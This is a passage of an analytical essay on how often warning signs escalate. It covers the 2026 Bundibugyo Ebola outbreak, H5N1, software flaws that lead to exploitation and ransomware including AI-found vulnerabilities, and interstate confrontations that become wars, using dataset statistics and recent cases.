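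Local people had noticed the deaths much earlier. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a Red Cross report of widespread fear in Mongbwalu since March 30, after a series of deaths with symptoms that fitted Ebola. Nobody can now confirm that the virus caused those deaths. But WHO's regional director said in August that genetic analysis pointed to a start in February, and that health workers had mistaken several early infections for more common diseases such as malaria. Nuzzo (2026) argues in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that suitable tests existed, but gaps in the system for using them delayed recognition of the outbreak.

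If the deaths in March were Ebola, 36 days passed before WHO heard about them, and 12 more before it declared an emergency. For most of that time, the warning sign had not reached any official system. The counts from Nigeria and South Korea leave out delays of this kind because a rumor becomes a signal only after someone reports it.

By the time the laboratory found the virus, the outbreak was already far too large to die out by chance. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to estimate how many people in the DRC had been infected by May 27. The first started from 240 reported deaths. If 30% of them were due to Ebola, a third of patients die and cases double every ten days, there had been about 450 cases. The second started from three infected travelers who had reached Uganda and gave about 945 cases,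 but at least two of them had gone there for medical care, which would make that estimate too high. Across all the assumptions used, the estimates ranged from about 280 to 2,520.

A simple calculation supports a start in February. If cases doubled every ten days from a single infection on February 20, there would have been about 780 by May 27. If the first infection had been on April 24, there would have been about ten by May 27, far fewer than the 125 the country had already confirmed.

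| 2026 | Confirmed cases in the DRC | New cases per day since the row above | Share who had died | Health zones affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 27 | 125 | | 14% | 13 |
| June 24 | 1,000 | 31 | 25% | 33 |
| September 7 | 6,757 | 77 | 48% | 61 |
| September 23 | 7,890 | 71 | 48% | 63 |
| December 2 | 12,550 | 67 | 49% | 69 |

The May figures come from Akem and Oben, and the June figures come from *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*. The rest are from WHO, and the latest appear in its *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

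The early numbers were misleading because they counted only laboratory-confirmed cases while 16% of samples were still waiting for a test. They also made the disease look much milder than it is, because many patients who would later die were still alive and deaths before testing were hard to confirm. The spread of confirmed cases from three health zones to 13 in 12 days was a clearer sign.

Since the summer, the DRC has confirmed around 70 cases a day. A steady daily number means R is close to 1, so the epidemic is no longer accelerating but is not under control. It remains an international emergency and added more than 4,600 cases in the ten weeks to December 2. WHO reports that health workers have been following up 79% to 84% of contacts each week, short of the 95% target, and that insecurity is making the work harder.

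When the 2026 outbreak began, the DRC had recorded 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks, and only one had passed 1,000 cases, a rate of about 6%. That epidemic, from 2018 to 2020, was in North Kivu and Ituri, which have also accounted for over 90% of recent cases in 2026. Of the four earlier outbreaks that began in North Kivu, only that one passed 20 cases, so the rate there was one in four. Health workers had a vaccine in all four, but they have none for Bundibugyo. An analyst in May 2026 would have had good reason to put the risk of passing 1,000 cases well above 6%, even before knowing how many people were already infected.

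### Uganda's contained outbreak

The same virus reached Uganda at least 15 times and never spread widely there. The first confirmed patient was a Congolese man who died in Kampala on May 14. Musoke's *Uganda Finally Gets Ebola Clearance From Who* (2026) reports a final count of 20 cases and two deaths. Fifteen of the 20 patients had caught the virus in the DRC, and the others were four health workers and a driver, according to New Vision's *Uganda is officially Ebola free* (2026).

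The 20 cases infected five people, so R in Uganda was about 0.25. Such limited spread was probably not just luck. If each of the 15 imported cases had spread the virus with an R of 1.5 and a *k* of 0.16, as in the example above, the chance of a large outbreak would have been about 80%. These values are illustrative, not estimates for Bundibugyo, but to infect thousands of people in the DRC, the virus must have had an R well above 1 there for some time.

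The two countries' responses differed visibly within two weeks. At the end of May, Uganda was following 436 contacts for nine confirmed cases, or about 48 per case. The DRC had listed 2,635 contacts for 125 confirmed cases, or 21 per case. That ratio falls to 2.6 if suspected cases are included. Uganda's health minister said that every confirmed case had a known link to another and that all identified contacts stayed in quarantine for 21 days.

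allAfrica's *New Ebola Case Found in Uganda Two Weeks After Last Case* (2026) reports that by late June Ugandan officials had also investigated more than 600 alerts from the public and found no Ebola in any of them. Uganda could be confident that the virus was not spreading unnoticed only because officials had checked these alerts.

Uganda and WHO disagreed about when the outbreak had ended. Both waited 42 days, twice the longest time the virus takes to cause symptoms, but they counted from different patients. Uganda's government counted from June 16, when the last Ugandan patient left the hospital, and declared the outbreak over on July 28. WHO counted from July 16, when the last imported patient left, and declared it over on August 27 (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown*, 2026). Few other fields have such a clear waiting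 period for deciding that a warning sign has come to nothing.

The countdown can also restart, because the epidemic in the neighboring country continues. By August, the virus had also reached France in a patient who had returned from a humanitarian mission, according to *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*.

### H5N1 bird flu

H5N1 has been a warning sign for decades. The virus first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when it killed six of 18 patients. From 2003 to August 2025, WHO counted about 990 human infections in 25 countries, nearly half of them fatal. Most of those infected had been in contact with infected animals, and none of the infections led to sustained spread between people. H5N1 made up 567 of the 2,396 events in the Western Pacific log, and 43% of the events in one year.

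In the branching model, if H5N1 could spread between people with an R of 1.5 and a *k* of 0.16, the chance that 990 separate infections would all die out is far below one in a trillion. The strains that have infected people so far therefore almost certainly have an R below 1. Unrecorded infections strengthen this conclusion, since they died out too.

But the danger is that the virus will change. As with the nurses' harmless lapses before Ebola, the failed chains of older strains are little evidence about a new one that spreads more easily. The record can, however, be used to limit estimates of how often such a change happens. H5N1 did not cause a pandemic in the 28 years from 1997 to 2025. By the 3/*n* rule, the yearly chance of one could be as high as 11%, while the less cautious formula that Quigley and colleagues proposed gives about 1.4%.

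Both figures cover only H5N1. The 2009 influenza pandemic came from an H1N1 virus that had developed in pigs, at a time when health agencies were recording hundreds of bird flu events.

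## How often does a software flaw or intrusion become a major cyberattack?

Some malicious code spreads between machines like an infection, but most warning signs in computer security appear before anything spreads. Researchers publish software flaws, and attackers exploit some of them to break in. Monitoring tools raise alerts, some of which point to real intruders. Some intruders go on to cause ransomware attacks, locking an organization's files and demanding payment, or disruption on a much larger scale. Each of these steps has its own forward rate.

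### Published flaws that attackers exploit

Published flaws get an identifier in a public catalog, so the denominator is unusually good. The numerator is harder, because nobody sees every attack.

Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, or about 1 for every 431 flaws disclosed in those months, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that it has evidence of attackers using, and *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) checked which newly published flaws reached that list within about seven months. The security company VulnCheck compares the number of flaws newly found to be exploited, whatever their age, with the number published in the same half-year (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).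 *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) used the broadest definition of exploitation, counting any attempt that security companies' sensors recorded, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw.

| Who counted | Flaws | Horizon | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Disclosed January to August 2026 | Up to 8 months | 0.23% (1 in 431) |
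| CISA's list | Published January to March 2026 | About 7 months | 0.29% (1 in 345) |
| CISA's list | Published mid-March to December 2025 | About 7 months | 0.34% (1 in 291) |
| VulnCheck | Newly exploited, against those published in the first half of 2026 | None | 1.4% (1 in 71) |
| Security companies' sensors | All published by the end of 2022 | July 2016 to December 2022 | 6.4% (1 in 16) |

The highest rate is 28 times the lowest. Google's figure is too low as a forecast, because attackers have had only days or weeks to use the flaws disclosed in August. CISA's list also misses many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines that VulnCheck runs as decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws. VulnCheck's ratio mixes old flaws with new ones, so it is not strictly a forward rate. Only 47.7% of the 884 flaws it first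 found exploited in 2025 had identifiers from that year (VulnCheck, 2026).

Flaws that reach CISA's list usually do so quickly. Of the 132 listed flaws in the 2025 group, 92 were on the list within 30 days of publication.

### Forecasting which flaws attackers will use

Companies fix only about 15% of their open software flaws in a month, so they have to choose which to fix first. Many go by a severity score from 0 to 10, which rates how much damage a flaw could do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that anyone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes a new EPSS score for every flaw each day.

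Jacobs and colleagues built the third version of EPSS from 6.4 million past records of a flaw coming under attack on a particular day. The model used 1,477 variables for each flaw, including its age, the software's maker, words in its description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published attack code. It is a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. The first version forecast attacks a year ahead, but users asked for 30 days, which is closer to their patching cycles.

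The researchers tested the third version by training it on data up to October 2022, scoring every flaw on December 1 and checking which ones were attacked over the next 30 days.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws chosen | Chosen flaws that came under attack | Attacked flaws that the rule caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| On CISA's list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
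| EPSS score of 36% or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

CISA's list records flaws that are confirmed to have been exploited and is not a forecast. A flaw on the list is likely to be attacked again, but the list omitted almost all the flaws that the sensors detected under attack that month.

The forecasts were also well calibrated. When Jacobs and colleagues plotted them against observed frequencies, the points lay close to the line of perfect calibration. Rare events produce low Brier scores, so the score of 0.0162 that they report, and call very low, is less impressive than it sounds. About 4% of flaws came under attack that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.039. EPSS's error was nearly 60% lower.

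Much of this success probably comes from predicting that existing attacks will continue. The sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000 flaws in that one month, about two-thirds as many as they had detected in six and a half years. Someone deciding what to patch needs to know about continuing attacks, but it is harder to predict which of the other flaws will be attacked next.

Martinuz and Ceravolo took each flaw's EPSS score 30 days after publication, removed flaws already on CISA's list of exploited flaws, and checked whether the 5% with the highest scores included those CISA added over the next 180 days. For 2025, the top 5% included 16 of the 40 added flaws, compared with 5 when ranked by severity score and an expected 2 if chosen at random. For early 2026, EPSS identified 3 of 11 and severity scores identified 4, too small a difference to be meaningful. Over both periods, EPSS missed 32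 of the 51 flaws. The test used a longer horizon than EPSS does and a narrower definition of exploitation, so it can't show whether the scores are calibrated.

Some EPSS scores rise only once there is more evidence. One flaw published in December 2025 scored 3.5% after a week and 64% after a month, and CISA listed it in March.

*FORGE* (2026) cites two other studies that found the same weakness, with EPSS scores often low or missing when serious flaws entered CISA's list. It also objects that EPSS counts published attack code as a signal without checking that the code works. That may matter more now, because much of the AI-written attack code published in 2025 did not work, according to CIO Dive. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that FIRST does not share the model or its underlying data, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the scores.

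Converting the scores to another horizon is risky too. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) gives a formula for the chance over a year, where *p* is the 30-day score:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(365/30)

A 2% monthly score becomes 22% over a year. The formula treats each month as independent, with the same odds, but attackers tend to return to the same flaws, so it will usually overstate the risk for a flaw that goes months without an attack.

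The fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, up from 0.514 for the fourth version. Guessing would score about 0.025. The company, which maintains the model, says it also improved the calibration, but the announcement includes no figures for this.

### Alerts that turn out to be real

Data on alerts are scarcer, because companies rarely publish them. Orange Cyberdefense, which monitors networks for other companies, investigated 129,395 potential incidents in the year to September 2023 and confirmed 25,076 of them, or 19%. The confirmed cases include employees misusing systems, so the share involving outside intruders was lower. The rate is also higher than it would be if the count included the raw alerts, most of which software discards before anyone investigates.

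Analysts' own impressions are gloomier. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic titled their 2022 interview study *99% False Positives*. Many of the analysts they interviewed said the tools had correctly spotted unusual activity that turned out to have an innocent explanation. A low forward rate here mostly reflects how often legitimate work looks unusual.

Getting used to false alarms can have serious consequences. In 2013, security software at the American retailer Target raised alerts about malicious code before thieves had taken most of the data. Staff did not act on the alerts in time, and the thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers.

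### Intrusions that end in ransomware

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found ransomware in 44% of 12,195 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2024. Ransomware accounted for 21% of the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, carried out in 2024. Both figures probably overstate how often an intrusion leads to ransomware, because victims of ransomware receive a demand, while a spy who quietly copies files may never be detected and counted.

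The British government's 2025 survey of ordinary businesses gives a much lower figure. It estimated that about 612,000 businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and that about 19,000 of them, or 3%, had suffered a ransomware crime. The rate per intrusion would be higher, because most of the 612,000 had only received fraudulent emails.

Of the 245 flaws CISA added to its list in 2025, attackers had used 24 (10%) in ransomware attacks, according to SecurityWeek. SecPod's *What Attackers Actually Exploited* counts 14 of 75 (19%) for April to June 2026. These are minimums because CISA marks the other flaws "unknown", which does not rule out ransomware.

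Defenders have little time to respond. In 2024, in cases where the attackers announced themselves, Mandiant found that the median time from break-in to announcement was less than a week. Defenders can still interrupt an attack in that time. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 3,400 organizations hit by ransomware, and in 2025 half of them had their data encrypted, down from 70% the year before. How often an intrusion becomes a major attack therefore depends partly on the response, as it did with conflict alerts in air traffic control.

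Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has the clearest count of incidents that cause harm beyond a single company. It handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 as nationally significant. Eighteen of the 429 (4%) reached its "highly significant" level, meaning serious harm to essential services, the government, the economy or a large share of the population.

Many of these attacks begin before the flaw is published, so its publication gives no warning. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 were first discovered through zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the software's maker has a fix. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024, and the annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, according to TechInformed.

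### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

Cyber losses have a heavy tail. Maillart and Sornette estimated in 2010 that the number of personal records stolen per breach follows a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.7, so a theft ten times as large is about one-fifth as likely. Losses distributed this way have no finite average, like the cost of nuclear accidents.

The average data breach costs $4.99 million, according to IBM's 2026 figures, cited in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026). The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, roughly 2,000 times as much.

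NotPetya began on June 27, 2017, when attackers used an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax and accounting program, to plant malicious code that copied itself from computer to computer. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not get their files back by paying. Within hours it had reached multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

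There had been several signs in the previous 15 weeks:

- In March, Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw.
- In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool for that flaw.
- On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.
- Less than a week later, a smaller ransomware outbreak called XData hit Ukraine, and the security company ESET linked it to M.E.Doc.

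WannaCry drew wide attention to the Windows flaw it exploited, and many companies patched it. But NotPetya had other ways to spread, so it also infected patched machines. XData was a warning about the route NotPetya took into Ukrainian companies, but it attracted far less attention than WannaCry because it did far less harm.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, began with a faulty update, not an attack. The security company sent the update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and systems went down at hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

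CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the crash to a mismatch that had been in its software since February. One component expected 21 inputs and another supplied 20. The company sent out four updates of the same type in March and April, and none caused trouble, because none used the 21st input. The July update did use it. Like the shuttle's safe landings, the four earlier updates were weak evidence that the software was safe. A test that used all 21 inputs would have found the fault. In 2010, a faulty update from McAfee, another security firm, had also crashed Windows computers around the world.

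The harm was so large because one supplier could reach millions of machines almost at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for the computers that had already installed it. If the company had first sent it to 1% of those computers, it would probably have crashed about 85,000. NotPetya's size also depended on how many organizations' computers were connected. Unlike an ordinary breach, which stays inside one organization, both events reached many organizations automatically, so the number of victims could multiply before anyone decided what to do.

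### Feared flaws that did less harm

Other flaws resembled the one behind WannaCry but led to much less harm. In May 2019, Microsoft warned that a flaw nicknamed BlueKeep could allow a similar worm (code that spreads by itself), and it took the unusual step of fixing versions of Windows it no longer supported. Nearly a million vulnerable computers were exposed on the internet. Attackers used BlueKeep that autumn, mostly to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no worm followed.

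In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw with the maximum severity score in a logging tool used by a huge number of programs. Attackers began exploiting it almost immediately. But in July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that they had exploited it less than many experts had predicted. The board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure that used the flaw, and it expected vulnerable copies of the tool to remain in use for a decade or more.

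One of these three feared flaws contributed to a global disaster within months, but we can't estimate a rate from three cases chosen for their fame. The two milder outcomes don't show that the warnings were wrong, because companies rushed to patch both flaws and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Log4Shell had the highest possible severity score and was widely attacked, but that was not enough to cause a catastrophe. Besides a serious flaw, the NotPetya attackers had a way into many organizations at once and wanted to destroy data.

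### What AI has changed

AI systems now find many flaws, and monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Exploitation has not kept pace. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Applying the older ratio to this year's flaws would give almost twice as many exploited flaws as VulnCheck found.

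Defenders face more exploited flaws even as the rate per flaw falls. Google's count of exploited flaws rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or 67% more per month. The count of those Google rates as high risk rose from 28 to 75, or four times as many per month. If attackers keep exploiting 1 in 431 disclosed flaws, they would eventually exploit about 12 of those disclosed in January and about 25 of those disclosed in August.

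VulnCheck found less change. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, similar to its counts for 2024 and 2025. The two companies watch different things, which may explain the gap. A third of VulnCheck's cases involve website management software, including many small plug-ins.

Estimates of speed depend on when the clock starts:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
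|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Microsoft: median time from discovery of a flaw to a usable attack | | Under 24 hours (2026) |

The fall from 120 to 80 days probably overstates how much faster attackers have become. The median covers every flaw that attackers first used in the period, whatever its age, so a surge of new flaws lowers it even if attackers take as long as before to use each one. Microsoft's figure, which Blake reports, measures how quickly someone can turn a flaw into a weapon, and most flaws that could become weapons never do.

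Attackers can move quickly in individual cases. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, and Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. According to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Google and Mandiant reported in November that an AI system had exploited already patched flaws without human input. The publication date may also be becoming a less useful starting point for measuring how fast attacks follow. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public fix was available.

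Flaws that AI finds have not been unusually likely to lead to attacks so far. Garrity traced 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its Project Glasswing, of which 126 had become published flaws and one had been exploited. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped, but these data end in June, whereas Google's count of exploited flaws runs to August. Google found that half of the flaws it attributes to AI let attackers run their own code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws.

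Older rates are therefore a poor guide to the chance that a new flaw will lead to an attack, and a worse guide to how much time defenders have to fix it. CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within three days, but the median time to fix a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days, according to a Moody's study covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

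## How often does a clash between states become a war?

The American government answered NotPetya with sanctions rather than force, and most hostile acts between states also stop short of war. Political scientists have compiled two long records of such acts. About 5% of the cases in one record became wars, compared with 17% in the other. The second figure is higher mostly because that record leaves out minor incidents.

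### Disputes and wars since 1816

The older record, Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, defines a dispute as a set of incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another state's government, forces, property or territory. Incidents between the same states over the same issue belong to one dispute if they are no more than six months apart. A war usually means a conflict with at least 1,000 military deaths.

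Gibler and Miller (2023) say in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* that they found thousands of errors in these data, spent more than nine years trying to get them fixed, and then published a corrected version. According to an online textbook chapter, *The Data*, the original version stops following a conflict once it becomes a war, while the corrected version follows it to the end.

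Gibler and Miller's *Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Data Set* (2023) covers 1,881 confrontations from 1816 to 2014. In 62 of them the most hostile act was a threat, in 591 a display of force such as a mobilization, in 1,126 a use of force such as an attack or a seizure, and in 102 a war. So 5.4% of confrontations, or 1 in 18, became wars. Among confrontations in which a state used force, 8.3% did.

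The researchers also estimated the lowest and highest plausible number of military deaths in each confrontation, so readers can work out the rate for other death thresholds.

| Military deaths | Confrontations | Share of all 1,881 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 578 | 31% | |
| More than 25 | 238–310 | 13–16% | 41–54% |
| More than 100 | 149–212 | 8–11% | 63–68% |
| At least 1,000 | 79–99 | 4–5% | 47–53% |
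| More than 10,000 | 30–43 | 1.6–2.3% | 38–43% |
| More than 100,000 | 8–9 | 0.4–0.5% | 21–27% |

About 14% to 17% of confrontations that killed at least one soldier went on to kill 1,000. Among those that killed more than 100, about half reached 1,000. The first figure needs careful interpretation because it combines shootings between border patrols with the opening hours of invasions. The table also gives no time frame, so a government can't use it to estimate whether the next 900 deaths would come within a week or a year.

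The rate also depends on how researchers separate one case from another. The original data list a dispute between Germany and Belgium from November 1939 to May 1940 separately from World War II, although the entry for the war already includes Belgium from August 1939. Each such duplicate adds a case that did not become a war. Under the six-month rule, a clash can also count as not becoming a war even if it leads to one seven months later.

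Half of the 1,881 confrontations began in the last 41 of the 199 years, from 1974 onward. There were more countries by then, and journalists reported more of what they did. Recording more minor incidents lowers the forward rate, the share of confrontations that become wars, even if states are no more peaceful. *Uncertainty*, another chapter of the same textbook, charts the corrected data by decade. Nearly a quarter of new disputes became wars in the worst decade, and far fewer did in many others.

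### Crises since 1918

The International Crisis Behavior Project counts a crisis when a state's leaders believe they face a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of military hostilities. Its *Version 16* dataset has 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, or about five a year. About 23 confrontations a year have begun since 1974, so most never become crises by this definition.

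*Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the crises since 1945 involved no violence, a third involved minor clashes, another quarter involved serious clashes and 17% became full-scale wars.

| Crises since 1945 | Reached serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| All | About 42% |
| Began with a violent act | 61% |
| Began with a nonviolent military move, such as a mobilization | 19% |
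| Began with a verbal, political or economic act | 23% |
| Leaders saw a threat to their state's existence | 69% |
| Leaders saw lower stakes | 37% |

Mobilizations and shows of force led to serious fighting no more often than words or sanctions did. The 61% figure for crises that began with violence is partly circular, because an invasion that starts a crisis counts as both the opening and the serious violence.

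Rao argues that these rates are the right starting point for judging a live crisis. The more obvious base rate, how often any two countries fight in a given year, is almost zero because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about.

In *Near crises in world politics*, Iakhnis and James (2019) studied near crises, a step below crises, in which leaders saw a threat and a deadline but no increased chance of fighting. They found 86 between 1918 and 2015 that never became crises, and compared them with 470 crises. That is more than five crises for every near crisis, the reverse of Heinrich's triangle, in which minor events greatly outnumber serious ones. Iakhnis and James attribute this to their narrow definition, but also acknowledge that mild cases are easy to miss because they attract little press coverage. The true number of near crises is probably much larger, so nobody can yet say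 what share of them escalate.

Clashes that start with violence or belong to a long-running rivalry tend to go further. A violent act set off 46% of the crises and 22% of the near crises. Long-running rivalries, which the project calls protracted conflicts, account for 58% of the crises and 34% of the near crises. The project lists 39 such rivalries, which have averaged about seven crises each. A few pairs of states account for far more than their share of crises, just as the Davis-Besse reactor, with seven, accounted for far more than its share of serious precursors.

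Neighbors probably also get into crises more easily, although the paper reports the opposite, that 68% of crises were between distant states, and calls this surprising. Its table counts 321 of the 470 crises (68%) as between neighbors but prints 20% beside that number. Only the counts reproduce the paper's test statistic, so the two percentages were evidently swapped. Neighbors were involved in 68% of crises and 38% of near crises, as earlier research would predict.

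### How far wars spread once they begin

Between 79 and 99 confrontations killed at least 1,000 soldiers, and eight or nine killed more than 100,000. Wars a hundred times as deadly were therefore about ten times as rare, which fits a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.5. At that α, a war ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare, and about 1 war in 100 would kill at least ten million soldiers. World War II is the only war in the data that did, and it accounts for about half of all the military deaths.

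The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars are as likely to grow this way as they ever were. Steven Pinker and others had cited the decades without a war between great powers as evidence that war was in decline. Braumoeller agreed that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but told an audience at the Modern War Institute that there is no long-term decline on any measure. In an interview with the Mershon Center, Braumoeller said of the escalation that produced the world wars, "Nothing has changed." A review in Law & Liberty quotes Braumoeller as saying that the two world wars were only slightly more likely to have happened by chance than the long peace since 1945.

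A rough calculation supports the point about luck. Two world wars in 199 years is a rate of about 1% a year, and at that rate the chance of going 81 years without another is about 44%. If the danger had halved in 1945, the chance would be about 67%. The long peace therefore favors the view that the danger halved over the view that it stayed the same by only 1.5 to 1. This doesn't show that the danger is unchanged, though, and other evidence could still support the view that nuclear weapons or trade have made great-power war less likely.

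A war can become very large because it starts with intense fighting, lasts a long time or intensifies as it goes on. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues compared these explanations using data on how civil and interstate wars developed between 1946 and 2008. They found that the largest wars got that way mainly through changes in intensity during the fighting, so a war's opening weeks are a poor guide to its final toll. Civil wars tended to calm down once they became very large, which limited their size.

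### Why governments fail to stop

War is expensive for both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer. James Fearon set out this puzzle in 1995. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. State A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost A 10 and B 15. By fighting, A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 and B 40 − 15 = 25. Both states would therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 75 to war. The width of that range, 25, equals the two costs combined.

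That range can disappear when the two sides disagree about who would win. If A thinks it would win 80% of the time, it will refuse anything below 70. If B thinks A would win only 40% of the time, it will refuse to give up more than 55, so no settlement satisfies both. Each side could correct the other's mistake by revealing its strength, but each also gains from exaggerating it, so neither believes the other's claims. *Uncertainty* gives the example of Saddam Hussein's Iraq, because Saddam had reasons to bluff about weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion in 2003. Small clashes can help because they give both sides better evidence of strength than claims do, and this may be one reason why most confrontations stay small.

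The other way a clash can become a war is through a promise that nobody can enforce. A state that expects to grow stronger can offer generous terms today, but its rival may prefer to fight now because it knows the state may demand more later.

Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied the trade-off between restraint and early escalation in the first three moves of 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. Holding back makes a government's promises more credible but may make it look weak. Striking early makes its threats more credible, but gives its rival less reason to trust a deal and makes it harder for the rival's leaders to back down in front of their public and allies. They found that states are more likely to match each other's escalation or restraint when the stakes are low. A sharp escalation meant to frighten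 the other side into stopping is therefore unlikely to work in a minor dispute.

Leaders also misread each other, especially under stress, and rivals with a history of crises bring old suspicions to each new one. In crises from 1918 to 2010, prior military hostility raised the odds of severe violence by more than half. Two-thirds of the crises that reached serious clashes or war came after a hostile period. The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how often hostile periods lead to violence, because it leaves out those that no crisis followed.

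### Two recent tests

India and Pakistan are among the world's most persistent rivals. On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 India fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Their air forces fought, and each country attacked the other's military bases with drones and missiles. On May 10 their military operations chiefs agreed by telephone to stop fighting. Together, the two governments acknowledged fewer than 100 deaths on their own sides.

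This four-day clash did not become a war by the 1,000-death standard, but it probably did escalate by Rao's broader standard, because the fighting was serious. It could therefore count either way when calculating the share of clashes that escalate.

Since India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they have had six well-known crises: the Kargil fighting of 1999, a long military standoff in 2001–02, and those that followed attacks in 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Only Kargil killed around 1,000 soldiers. That suggests about one crisis in six becomes a war, but the rate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from below 1% to 64%, and it is probably too high because it counts only well-known crises. It may still be too low for the next crisis. In 2016 India raided close to the disputed border, in 2019 it bombed a site inside Pakistan, and in 2025 it hit air bases. If each crisis starts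 from where the last one ended, the earlier crises that ended without war are weaker evidence about the next.

The conflict with Iran also resumed after it seemed to have stopped. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later, and a ceasefire took hold on June 24. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths, soldiers and civilians combined, so whether those twelve days were a war depends on whose deaths are counted. On February 28, 2026, 249 days after the ceasefire, American and Israeli forces attacked again. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

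An analyst who followed the June fighting for six months would have recorded it as contained. Under the six-month rule for disputes, the June fighting would also count as a separate case from the war of 2026, unless a researcher found a threat or show of force in between serious enough to link them.

The second war has been much harder to stop. In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal with a two-month negotiating period. Vice President JD Vance led the American team at talks in Switzerland, and AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026) reported progress. Attacks continued, and the two sides then agreed to halt them and let ships pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. At the start of November, days of talks with Qatari mediators changed the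 proposals but brought no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with* (2026).

As of December 6, the war was in its tenth month, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than at first. The United States says it is blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claims control of the strait. Between December 4 and 6, a British maritime agency recorded six incidents involving tankers in the region and classed five as attacks. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was describing the problem of unenforceable promises when he said "There is no trust" and accused the Americans of starting a war or breaking agreements in the middle of every negotiation.

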